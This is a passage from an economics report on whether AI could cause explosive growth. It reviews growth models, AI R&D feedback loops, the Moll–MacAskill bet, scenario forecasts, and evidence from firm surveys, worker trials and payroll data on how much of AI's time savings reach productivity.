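| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 8 |

With a fixed workforce, the second unit of capital adds 0.32 units of output but the eighth adds only 0.12, because there are fewer people to use each machine. Eventually all savings go toward replacing worn-out equipment, and growth stops unless technology improves.

If machines can do whatever workers do, population no longer limits *L*. Companies can double both inputs by building more machine workers along with other equipment, and output then doubles too (2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2). The return on new investment therefore never falls, and the economy can keep growing by reinvesting part of what it makes.

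How fast the economy grows depends on how much people save and what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth reaches 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that people save. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost is roughly the same, based on the price of computer hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. They assume no technological progress.

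If a machine worker cost ten times as much, growth in the same model would be about 6%. The $15,000 cost covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, which physical work would require. The 30% figure also doesn't account for wear. If companies had to replace a fifth of their machine workers and a twentieth of their other capital every year, growth would be about 15%, still several times today's rate.

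### Why growth could keep accelerating

Growth in this model is fast but steady. It would accelerate if machine workers also did research, because any number of factories can use the same idea. Estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu take from US data imply that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%, even allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling every input, including research, would then multiply output by 2.5. The larger economy could fund more research and build more machines, so the next doubling would come sooner.

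Shortages of land or energy might keep output from doubling when capital doubles. But on these numbers, growth would still accelerate if doubling capital raised output more than 1.6-fold, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.

This argument could also explain the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years. Davidson points out that world growth accelerated greatly over the 10,000 years before that. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since a company can turn revenue directly into more AI workers. But the data on ancient economies are poor, and some economists think institutions mattered more than population.

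Charles Jones agrees that there would be increasing returns if machines replaced all labor in production and research. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes him on this, but warns that growth models become less trustworthy the further economists take them from the conditions they were designed for. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same warning about their own estimate. The main dispute is therefore over whether and when machines will replace all labor.

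### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The feedback could start inside AI companies long before machines do every job. Better AI would do more AI research, which would produce better AI. This loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the amount of research AI can then do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that a doubling of effort yields 1.2 to 1.9 doublings in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, returns stayed that high and nothing else interfered, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

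People still do part of the research, however, and Tadepalli (2026) asks in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* whether AI progress could speed itself up despite this, with a fixed number of chips. For that to happen, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It also has to get more work out of each chip, because companies would otherwise spread the same chips ever more thinly as AI takes over more tasks.

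Progress sustains itself only if both kinds of return exceed one. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty. Progress sustains itself in 49% of his simulations, including none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists chips for both uses as possible bottlenecks, along with data and human judgment.

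### Objections to the bottleneck models

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, in which new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey expects inventors to concentrate instead on the tasks that hold everything else back, because automating them would pay best.

High wages have given companies an incentive to automate human work for more than a century, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Some bottlenecks, such as drug trials, also can't be removed with money. The objection is strongest if AI lets inventors succeed at tasks they failed at before.

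Coey also suggests treating AI as extra workers. The output of task *i* would then be

*Y*ᵢ = ψₖᵢ *K*ᵢ + ψₗᵢ *L*ᵢ + ψ_dᵢ *D*ᵢ

where *D*ᵢ is the number of digital workers on the task, ψ_dᵢ is how much each of them produces, and companies can increase their total number by investing. But Jones and Tonetti already let capital replace people at any task. Digital workers therefore change the result only if they can do things that other machines can't. This seems a good description of programming, where AI already works somewhat like an employee, but not yet of rewiring a house.

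Another objection is that numbers fitted to the past 40 years may not describe the next 20. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments, which would raise the return on research. AI might also make people more productive at bottleneck tasks without replacing them. For example, an electrician with a good AI assistant might finish more jobs in a day. In the model, however, human and machine workers on the same task don't help each other. Both possibilities are plausible, but Coey admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal and that "it takes a model to beat a model". The case for explosive growth also relies on past data, including the estimate that doubling research raises technology by 25%.

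Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once people no longer do the bottleneck tasks. He thinks AI learns general skills in a way that earlier machines didn't, so the slow historical decline in human tasks is a poor guide to the future. Things like energy would then limit growth. He accepts that people might still care for patients with dementia or play professional sport, but says industry could expand without either.

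Industry could expand without them, but GDP includes them, so Baumol's effect could still slow measured growth. McCluskey's argument works better as a forecast of industrial output than of GDP.

Models can also produce runaway growth without assuming that capital and labor are substitutes. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines at first complement workers, but their use generates data that lets machines take over more tasks, until production hardly depends on human labor. As in the other models of explosive growth, this result requires the range of automated tasks to keep expanding.

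### Moll and Imas on growth rates and income levels

Growth compounds, so a forecast that sounds modest can imply an extraordinary rise in incomes. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
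| 10% | 4 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

They suspect that most people who think about income levels will choose lower growth rates. Even a doubling of income in 15 years would be remarkable. A slow start also requires faster growth later. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, income has to grow 6.1% a year for the remaining ten to double by year 15.

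The exercise shows how unusual double-digit growth would be, but not that it is impossible. Moll and Imas say that standard theory does not rule it out, and that a model they teach to undergraduates produces it with innocuous-looking numbers. They think it is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because it requires five assumptions to hold at the same time.

For growth to accelerate sharply, automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy, not just software and offices. People also have to keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated, which is Baumol's point. That second condition fails if their spending shifts toward messy jobs that machines can't finish, scarce physical goods, or services they want from a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts such a shift, toward a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them.

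Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the author Martin Ford, who points out that workers are also customers, so mass automation could leave too few buyers. The owners of the machines could spend the money instead, or invest it in more machines, but they would build factories only if they expected to sell the output.

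The other two assumptions are that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the new value and that automated research makes technology improve explosively. If one assumption failed, growth would not necessarily return to 2%. Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4–5% allows for a large effect from AI.

### The bet

Moll has bet $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill that growth will not explode by the end of 2033. Three other people have made similar bets, bringing the total to $240,000 against $60,000. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is in any quarter at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. AI systems don't count as people in this calculation, even if statisticians start including them in the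 population.

The 4:1 odds imply a 20% chance of such growth. They may understate the chance that people who expect an explosion would give it, because a payment would matter less to them in a world where everyone was suddenly much richer. The bet also sets a high threshold. If the economy grew 12% a year from 2028 to 2033, Moll would win, even though his forecast for the next 10 to 15 years would be badly wrong.

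### Anthropic's three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published three scenarios for the US economy in September 2026. Korinek, Charles Jones and their colleagues attach no probabilities to them. All three scenarios use the same task model, with an elasticity of 0.5, and start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026. They differ in their assumptions about 2030.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
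|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

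The share of work done with AI is more than seven times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while the gain on each piece of work (measured in logarithms) is less than three times as large. Most of the difference between the scenarios therefore comes from how much work AI can be used for and how widely people adopt it. The extreme scenario also depends on capital, with GDP only 21% higher if the economy has trouble adding data centers and equipment, but 43% higher if it can add any amount at the same cost.

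The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply growth of about 5% in 2030. That would be close to the substantial scenario and faster than in any year of the dotcom boom.

Growth in the extreme scenario would be just high enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet, even though AI does no physical work in the model and faster research raises labor productivity by less than 1%. Growth could therefore reach double digits, at least for a year or two, without full automation or explosive research across the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu make the related argument that automating a lot of work quickly would cause a burst of growth, though possibly a temporary one. The extreme scenario does assume very rapid progress in AI itself, which Korinek and colleagues note could include gains from AI improving AI.

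The same scenario illustrates Ford's worry about customers. Workers as a group earn about as much in 2030 as they would without AI, and capital owners receive almost all the extra income. The model doesn't include the fall in demand that could follow if people lost their jobs and spent less.

### Where the two sides disagree

Everyone in this debate can accept that growth would be very fast if machines did all the work, and slower if people had to do an essential part of it. They disagree about which essential tasks will still need people, how soon the others will be automated, and what customers will want.

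Physical work is the hardest case. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers an economy in which computers do the mental work and people do the physical work. If the two have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, computing power that grows 20% a year adds 10 percentage points to growth, even without robots. With an elasticity below one, the boost would eventually fade. Cheap general-purpose robots would make the elasticity matter much less, which is why McCluskey's forecast depends so heavily on them.

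Even with robots, a shortage of materials could limit growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times today's GDP with current methods. The world economy would take a century to reach that size at 3.5% growth, but only 13 years at 30%, which would leave far less time to open mines, build power stations and find substitutes. New technology can make resources go much further, but nobody knows how quickly.

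Some forecasts that seem to disagree about timing are compatible. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by 2100, while Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080. McCluskey and Moll do disagree, because McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two camps stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about how often history changes abruptly.

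The effect of people's preference for human work depends on how much they spend on that work. Suppose the automated part of the economy grows 30% a year, the human part doesn't grow at all, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Initial spending on human work | Growth in the first year | Average growth over ten years | Most that output can ever grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 24% | 20 times |
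| 20% | 23% | 14% | 5 times |
| 50% | 13% | 6% | 2 times |

Double-digit growth could last a decade even if people moderately preferred human teachers, nurses and musicians, but that preference would eventually end it. If half of all spending went to human work from the start, average growth would be close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Total growth may depend on things that technologists rarely study, such as whether parents will accept an AI teacher.

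### What modest growth in 2026 says about this view

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. If AI did that 1.4% perfectly and for free, and everyone it replaced moved to other jobs, output in their model would rise by less than 2%. Both sceptics and believers in explosive growth should therefore expect ordinary growth today.

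For the same reason, the growth figures don't support the view that growth will accelerate sharply. Someone who expects an explosion only when automation is nearly complete can explain away any number of slow years, and so can someone who blames slow reorganisation. Forecasts with dates are easier to test. The three Anthropic scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so GDP can't yet be used to tell them apart, but the share of work done with AI can. That share would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030.

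## Evidence on how firms use AI and what happens to the time it saves

When an employee drafts a report in half the usual time, the employer's output per hour rises only if the employee spends the saved time producing something else of value, or if the company pays for fewer hours. Researchers have measured many of the steps between a faster worker and a more productive firm, and the gain appears to shrink along the way.

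### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% had between 21 September and 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) uses the same survey to calculate recent averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine.

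Earlier figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in any business function. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said yes to the old question in September 2023 and about 10% did in late 2025.

Other surveys find far more use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms in a four-country survey of executives used AI, and 78% of those in the United States. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, when the Census Bureau's figure for American firms was about 18%.

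| US measure, late 2025 | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau, each firm counted equally | 18% |
| Census Bureau, larger firms given more weight | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Executive survey, language models only | 54% |
| Executive survey, any AI | 78% |

One reason for the gap is how the surveys count firms. The Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each, and about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. The US executive survey weights firms by their number of employees, so its 78% is roughly the share of workers whose firm uses AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks differences in who is sampled and counted probably matter most.

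But weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds that weighting by employment raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only around 30% told the Bureau in early 2026 that they used AI.

Question wording probably explains much of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies to tick, including robotics, image processing and data processing with machine learning. A manufacturer with a machine-vision camera might tick a box on that list but answer no when the Census Bureau asks about "Artificial Intelligence". Counting only language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, lowers the US figure from 78% to 54%.

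The surveys also differ in who answers them. A chief executive may know about uses that another employee has never heard of, and about a tenth of Census survey respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say they use it.

Some headlines rely on narrower samples. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the data come from Ramp, a payments company, and cover its own customers. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the exact figure as 55.9%, which counts any business that paid anything for AI that month.

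### How much they use it

A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee asks a chatbot a question or the whole company depends on AI, so adoption rates are weak evidence about productivity. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. Of the executives, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour and 7% used it for more than five hours. In a companion survey of about 3,000 American workers, the average was 1.8 hours.

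If AI doubles an employee's speed during those 1.8 hours, it saves another 1.8 hours of work, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Today's level of use therefore limits the gain, however capable the technology is.

Companies also spend little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 finance chiefs and other senior executives for a project by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median company with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, about a dollar a day. Larger companies expected to spend $258. More than half of the money goes to subscriptions, services and training.

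Some large companies use AI much more heavily. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model grade the annual reports that America's largest listed companies file with regulators. In 2025, 11% of the companies had built AI deeply into their business, and another 10% used it in production. About two thirds of the heaviest users were technology companies. The law forbids misleading statements in these reports, so they are more reliable than press releases. However, a company may use AI without describing it to investors.

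Use of AI is growing quickly. British executives' use rose from 0.9 hours a week in early 2025 to 1.4 hours a week within a year, and the Census adoption rate among the largest American firms rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026. Most of the evidence on pay, output and profits comes from 2025 or earlier, so it reflects lighter use of weaker tools.

### Trials of individual workers

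In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who may use AI. This removes a common source of error, since people who choose to use AI may already be faster or keener than their colleagues. Imas has collected several recent trials, most of which found sizeable gains.

In one of the largest trials, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Programmers with the AI coding assistant completed 26% more code changes, but their success rate at building the code into a working program fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that some of the extra activity was trial and error.

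Guillermo Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. AI raised everyone's scores but helped people with less education most, closing about three quarters of the gap between them and more educated people. When the researchers took the assistant away, most of the gap came back, so AI had improved people's work much more than their skills.

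Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI to produce advertisements. People paired with AI produced about 73% more per worker than those in human pairs. The researchers then published the ads and measured how many viewers clicked on them. AI partners helped with the text, but human pairs made better images.

A Swedish trial tested AI in everyday breast-cancer screening. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the screening found 29% more cancers. A hospital could use the saved hours to see more patients or shorten waiting lists, but the trial did not measure whether any did.

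### When AI slows people down

Frey cites a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as evidence for his verification tax. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. AI made them 19% slower. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

In February 2026, METR described a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Many programmers declined to take part, or held back some of their tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. The missing tasks probably included those where AI helped most, so the true saving may have been larger.

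The slowdown in the first trial was therefore probably specific to early 2025 tools and to experts working on familiar code. The finding about perception may last longer. If programmers can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster or slower, workers' survey estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than timed trials.

AI can also hinder learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the AI to explain its code scored much higher than those who let it do all the work. A firm could therefore gain some speed now but have less capable staff later.

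The size of the gain also depends heavily on the task. In a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with AI worked 25% faster than those without it on tasks that suited the AI. They did 19 percentage points worse on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, apparently because they trusted its wrong answers.

### Korean workers and their saved time

Trials test people on one kind of task, often one that suits AI. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh of the Bank of Korea looked instead at the whole working week, surveying 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had ever used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the previous week.

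Workers who had recently used AI said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the average saving was 1.4%. About half the users saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20%.

About 70% of the time AI saved a typical user came from a single task. AI cut the time spent on data analysis and problem solving by 11.8%, but slightly increased the time spent on some other tasks, such as handling customer complaints.

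Suh and Oh also asked users to rate how much they now produced in each task, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and extra output was practically zero (0.008). More than a third of users reported producing less, and about 40% of that group said it was because they weren't yet used to the tools.

AI could have raised average output even if the correlation between time saved and extra output is near zero. Suppose AI makes two translators equally faster. One translates the same number of pages and takes longer breaks, so she reports saved time but no extra output. The other works the same hours and translates more pages, so he reports extra output but no saved time. In an office full of such people, those who saved more time would have increased their output less, even though AI had raised everyone's potential output. The near-zero correlation does show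 that the people who save the most time don't generally use it to do more work. The answers are also rough guesses, which tend to push any correlation toward zero.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly take the time AI saves them as leisure on the job, such as breaks and idle time. The share of work time that AI users spent on such leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. But that is only about a third of the 3.8% of work time that users said they saved, so much of the rest probably went to other tasks or shorter days.

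An employee with a fixed workload has little reason to tell her boss that her work now takes less time. If she finishes early but stays at her desk, her day is easier, but her employer still pays for the same hours and gets the same work, so labor productivity doesn't change. Suh and Oh find that people who save more time are more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output is the same.

### Danish pay records

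Payroll records are much more reliable than survey answers about time and output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbots to official Danish records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could plausibly affect. Imas summarises the 2026 version of their paper.

At Danish firms that provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had tried AI at work, 28% used it every day and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on Danish workers' earnings, wages or recorded hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

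About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, as had 17% of those at firms that encouraged AI use. Many of these tasks came from using AI, such as checking its output or fitting it into existing procedures, so some of the time AI saves goes into managing it. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for workers who changed occupation after adopting chatbots, but too few did so to affect the average.

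Productivity may have risen even though pay did not change, because employers can keep a gain as profit and wages may take years to adjust. But a large gain would probably have shown up somewhere in the records, for instance as fewer hours, more hiring or a change in total wages. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots looked no different from the others on employment or total wages. The data end in 2024, before companies had today's AI agents.

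In a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of American firms said AI had not affected their total employment over the previous six months, Tabarrok notes.

### Experiments on whole businesses

Very few experiments have measured AI's effect on a whole business, and the results are mixed. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned some of 640 small business owners in Kenya to receive an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest to receive a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no clear difference to average revenue or profit.

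That average combines gains of about 15% for businesses that were already doing well with losses of 8–10% for those that were struggling. In Argentina, by contrast, AI helped the weaker performers most, possibly because participants there faced a defined problem, while a shop owner has to decide which problem to ask about and whether the advice is any good. If so, the owner's judgment limited how much the AI helped. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a better one might make fewer harmful suggestions.

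Results from online retail are more positive. In seven field experiments in 2023 and 2024, Lu Fang and colleagues found that customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. Sales are closer than time savings to what GDP measures. However, the economy gains less than the retailer if some of the extra buyers would otherwise have bought from a competitor.

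Extra output can also be worth little. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel (2026) report that the number of new books published tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. The top 100 new titles in each category were no better than before, though the top 1,000 were better. Readers may still benefit from wider choice, but tripling the number of titles is far from tripling what publishing contributes to the economy.

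Yu and colleagues find no link between AI use and revenue per employee among the largest American companies. Profit margins are higher at the companies that use AI most deeply, after a dip at earlier stages that resembles the J-curve. The study only compares companies, so it can't show whether AI caused the higher margins. Aldasoro and colleagues did try to isolate AI's effect, using European firms, and estimate that it raised labor productivity by 4%.

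### Why two surveys of executives disagree

Executives see their whole company, so they could in principle report whether the gains from AI show up at that level. Two large surveys of executives, conducted at nearly the same time, produced very different answers.

| | *Firm Data on AI* | Duke–Federal Reserve survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Past three years | 2025 |
| Meaning of productivity | Volume of sales per employee | Output per worker |
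| Smallest reported increase | Up to 5%, counted as 2.5% | 1–5%, counted as 3% |
| Largest reported increase | Over 5%, counted as 7.5% | Over 10%, counted as 15% |
| Average gain | 0.29% | 1.8% |

About nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over three years. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported an average productivity gain from AI of 1.8% in 2025 alone.

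Comparing a share of firms with an average gain can exaggerate the difference between surveys. If 89% of firms report no gain and the rest report gains of about 2.6%, the average is the 0.29% that Yotzov and colleagues calculate. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if the other 11% had all chosen the highest answer, and the researchers had counted it as 15%, the average would still have been below the finance chiefs' 1.8%, so a larger share of the finance chiefs must have reported gains.

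The definition of productivity matters more. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which executives can look up. An executive asked about "output per worker" may think instead of how quickly staff now write reports or prepare forecasts.

The finance chiefs' other answers support this explanation. Baslandze and colleagues also asked them how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, then subtracted employee growth from revenue growth. The result is a 0.6% gain in revenue per employee for 2025, a third of the gain the finance chiefs reported directly. Most of the gap between the two surveys therefore disappears once both measure sales or revenue per employee.

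Differences between the samples seem to explain less. The Duke–Federal Reserve sample has many firms in finance, manufacturing and professional services, and its basic results count each firm equally. But the 0.6% stays the same when Baslandze and colleagues reweight the firms to match the US economy. Nationality doesn't explain the difference either, because the American executives in the four-country survey reported no larger gains than the British or German ones.

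Finance chiefs reported larger gains than their companies' revenue shows, and Baslandze and colleagues think this is mainly because revenue takes time to catch up. Staff may already work better while the company is still learning how to profit from it. As evidence, they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the gains in revenue per employee that those executives expected for 2026.

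That match is weak evidence, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same people. Alternatively, executives may overestimate what AI does for their staff, as METR's programmers overestimated what it did for them. Or the gains may be real but never reach revenue, because staff use the saved time for breaks or work that customers don't pay for, or lose it waiting for a colleague's approval. Actual revenue for 2026 will help distinguish these explanations.

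The answer "no effect" isn't fully reliable either, because an executive would hardly notice a gain of half a percent over three years among other changes in prices, products and staff. Many firms with small gains may have reported none, so the true average could be somewhat higher than 0.29%.

Executives in the four-country survey forecast that AI would raise productivity over the next three years by 1.4% on average, and by 2.3% in the United States. The average forecast is about five times the average gain they reported for the previous three years, but both forecasts amount to less than one percentage point a year.

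### What the findings say about the competing explanations

The studies come from different countries and years, so they don't all measure the same gain. Comparing their results still gives a rough idea of how much a gain can shrink.

| What researchers measured | Gain |
|---|---|
| Programmers' completed code changes, in trials | 26% |
| Korean AI users' working time | 3.8% saved |
| All Korean workers' time | 1.4% saved |
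| Revenue per employee in 2025, from US finance chiefs' answers | 0.6% |
| Sales per employee over three years, in four countries | 0.29% |

The largest drop is between the first two rows, mainly because AI does only a small part of most people's work. This fits every explanation for today's modest growth but fits poorly with the claim that AI caused most of the recent rise in US productivity. Gains of 0.3% to 0.6% are much closer to Furman's estimate of about half a percentage point in total.

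Firms still use AI little and spend little on it, which supports Acemoglu's view that its gains are small. The trials support his view less, since time savings of a quarter or more on suitable tasks are common and the Swedish screening trial found a much larger reduction in work. His forecast holds only if use stays limited for ten years, and use is currently rising fast.

The weak-link model would predict the Korean finding that most savings come from one task. The Kenyan experiment also fits the model, since more advice did not help owners who apparently lacked the judgment to use it.

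The evidence conflicts on whether firms must reorganise before they benefit from AI. Some workers with fixed workloads keep the time AI saves them, a gain that better management could capture, and the startup experiment by Kim and others suggests that firms benefit from changing how they work. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not outperformed others after two years, and the American companies that used AI most deeply had no more revenue per employee than others. These results show that giving people AI and training is not enough, but they do not refute the view that firms must reorganise first, because a firm can encourage AI or use it heavily without redesigning its work.

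GDP also misses the value of the extra leisure. If 37% of workers gain leisure equal to 1.3% of their time, the total is about 0.5% of all working time. Valued at their wages, this leisure would be worth around 0.3% of GDP, about half of Stanford's estimate of what American consumers gain from generative AI. This benefits workers, but it is too small to mean that GDP is missing an economic boom.

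None of these findings directly tests Baumol's argument, which concerns what happens after a firm becomes more productive. A company that gets the same work from the same staff has no cost savings to pass on to customers. If much of the gain from AI is still being lost inside firms, AI would have had little effect on prices and spending so far.

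## Evidence on whether prices, spending and jobs follow Baumol's pattern

AI may have had little effect on prices and spending so far, but computers have been automating parts of the economy for decades, so the fastest-improving sectors should already show Baumol's pattern. In his model, when a sector's productivity grows faster than the rest of the economy's, its relative price and share of spending fall, and jobs move to the sectors that improve slowly.

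The prediction about prices is the safest, because competition should lower prices wherever costs fall. The predictions about spending and jobs hold only if the elasticity of substitution is below one. If a sector's relative prices fall but its share of spending does not, that is evidence against a Baumol slowdown, at least for that sector.

### The information sector's contribution to growth

The US information sector includes publishing (which covers software), broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy. But the sector's growth has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so only 6 percentage points of the latest rise are unusual.

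The sector produced 5.6% of GDP at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry*. Its 6-point acceleration could therefore have added roughly 0.3 points to national growth (6 × 5.6%).

| Growth in output per worker | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Average since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Information sector | 13.7% | 7.7% |
| Whole economy | 2.2% | 1.2% |
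| of which information | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| of which everything else | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

(Both columns use the sector's share of GDP at the end of 2025.)

The information sector, with only 1.8% of the country's jobs, therefore accounted for about a third of the growth in output per worker, which is also its share in an average year. Growth elsewhere sped up in roughly the same proportion, and most of the national pickup came from outside the sector.

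The 0.3 points are still about twice the yearly contribution that Furman's estimate implies for AI in the whole economy. AI probably did not cause all 0.3 points. A data center employs few people, so renting out more servers raises output per worker even if nobody works any faster. The sector was also becoming more important before generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues found that software-producing industries, about 6% of the nonfarm economy, contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in US TFP growth after 2017.

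Part of the 13.7% may also come from job losses. The sector's output rose 9.9% over 2025, according to figures from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. If output was still growing at that pace in mid-2026, the sector must have had about 3% fewer workers than a year earlier. Each information worker accounts for roughly three times as much output as the average American worker, so national output per worker falls when one of them moves to an average job elsewhere. Moves on that scale would take about 0.1 percentage points off the sector's contribution to national growth.

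### Lower prices and a larger share

The sector's prices have behaved as Baumol predicted. The price of its value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other industries, fell about 1.6% a year between early 2010 and early 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. It then stayed almost flat for three years, and fell 1.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Most other prices were rising, so it fell even more relative to them.

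Spending has not followed the predicted pattern. *Value Added by Industry*, from the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive of economic data, lists the sector's value added in dollars.

| Information sector | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of output (2017 = 100) | 171.5 | 188.5 | +9.9% |
| Price (2017 = 100) | 93.9 | 92.5 | −1.4% |
| Value added | $1,626bn | $1,761bn | +8.3% |
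| Share of GDP | 5.5% | 5.6% | +0.1 points |

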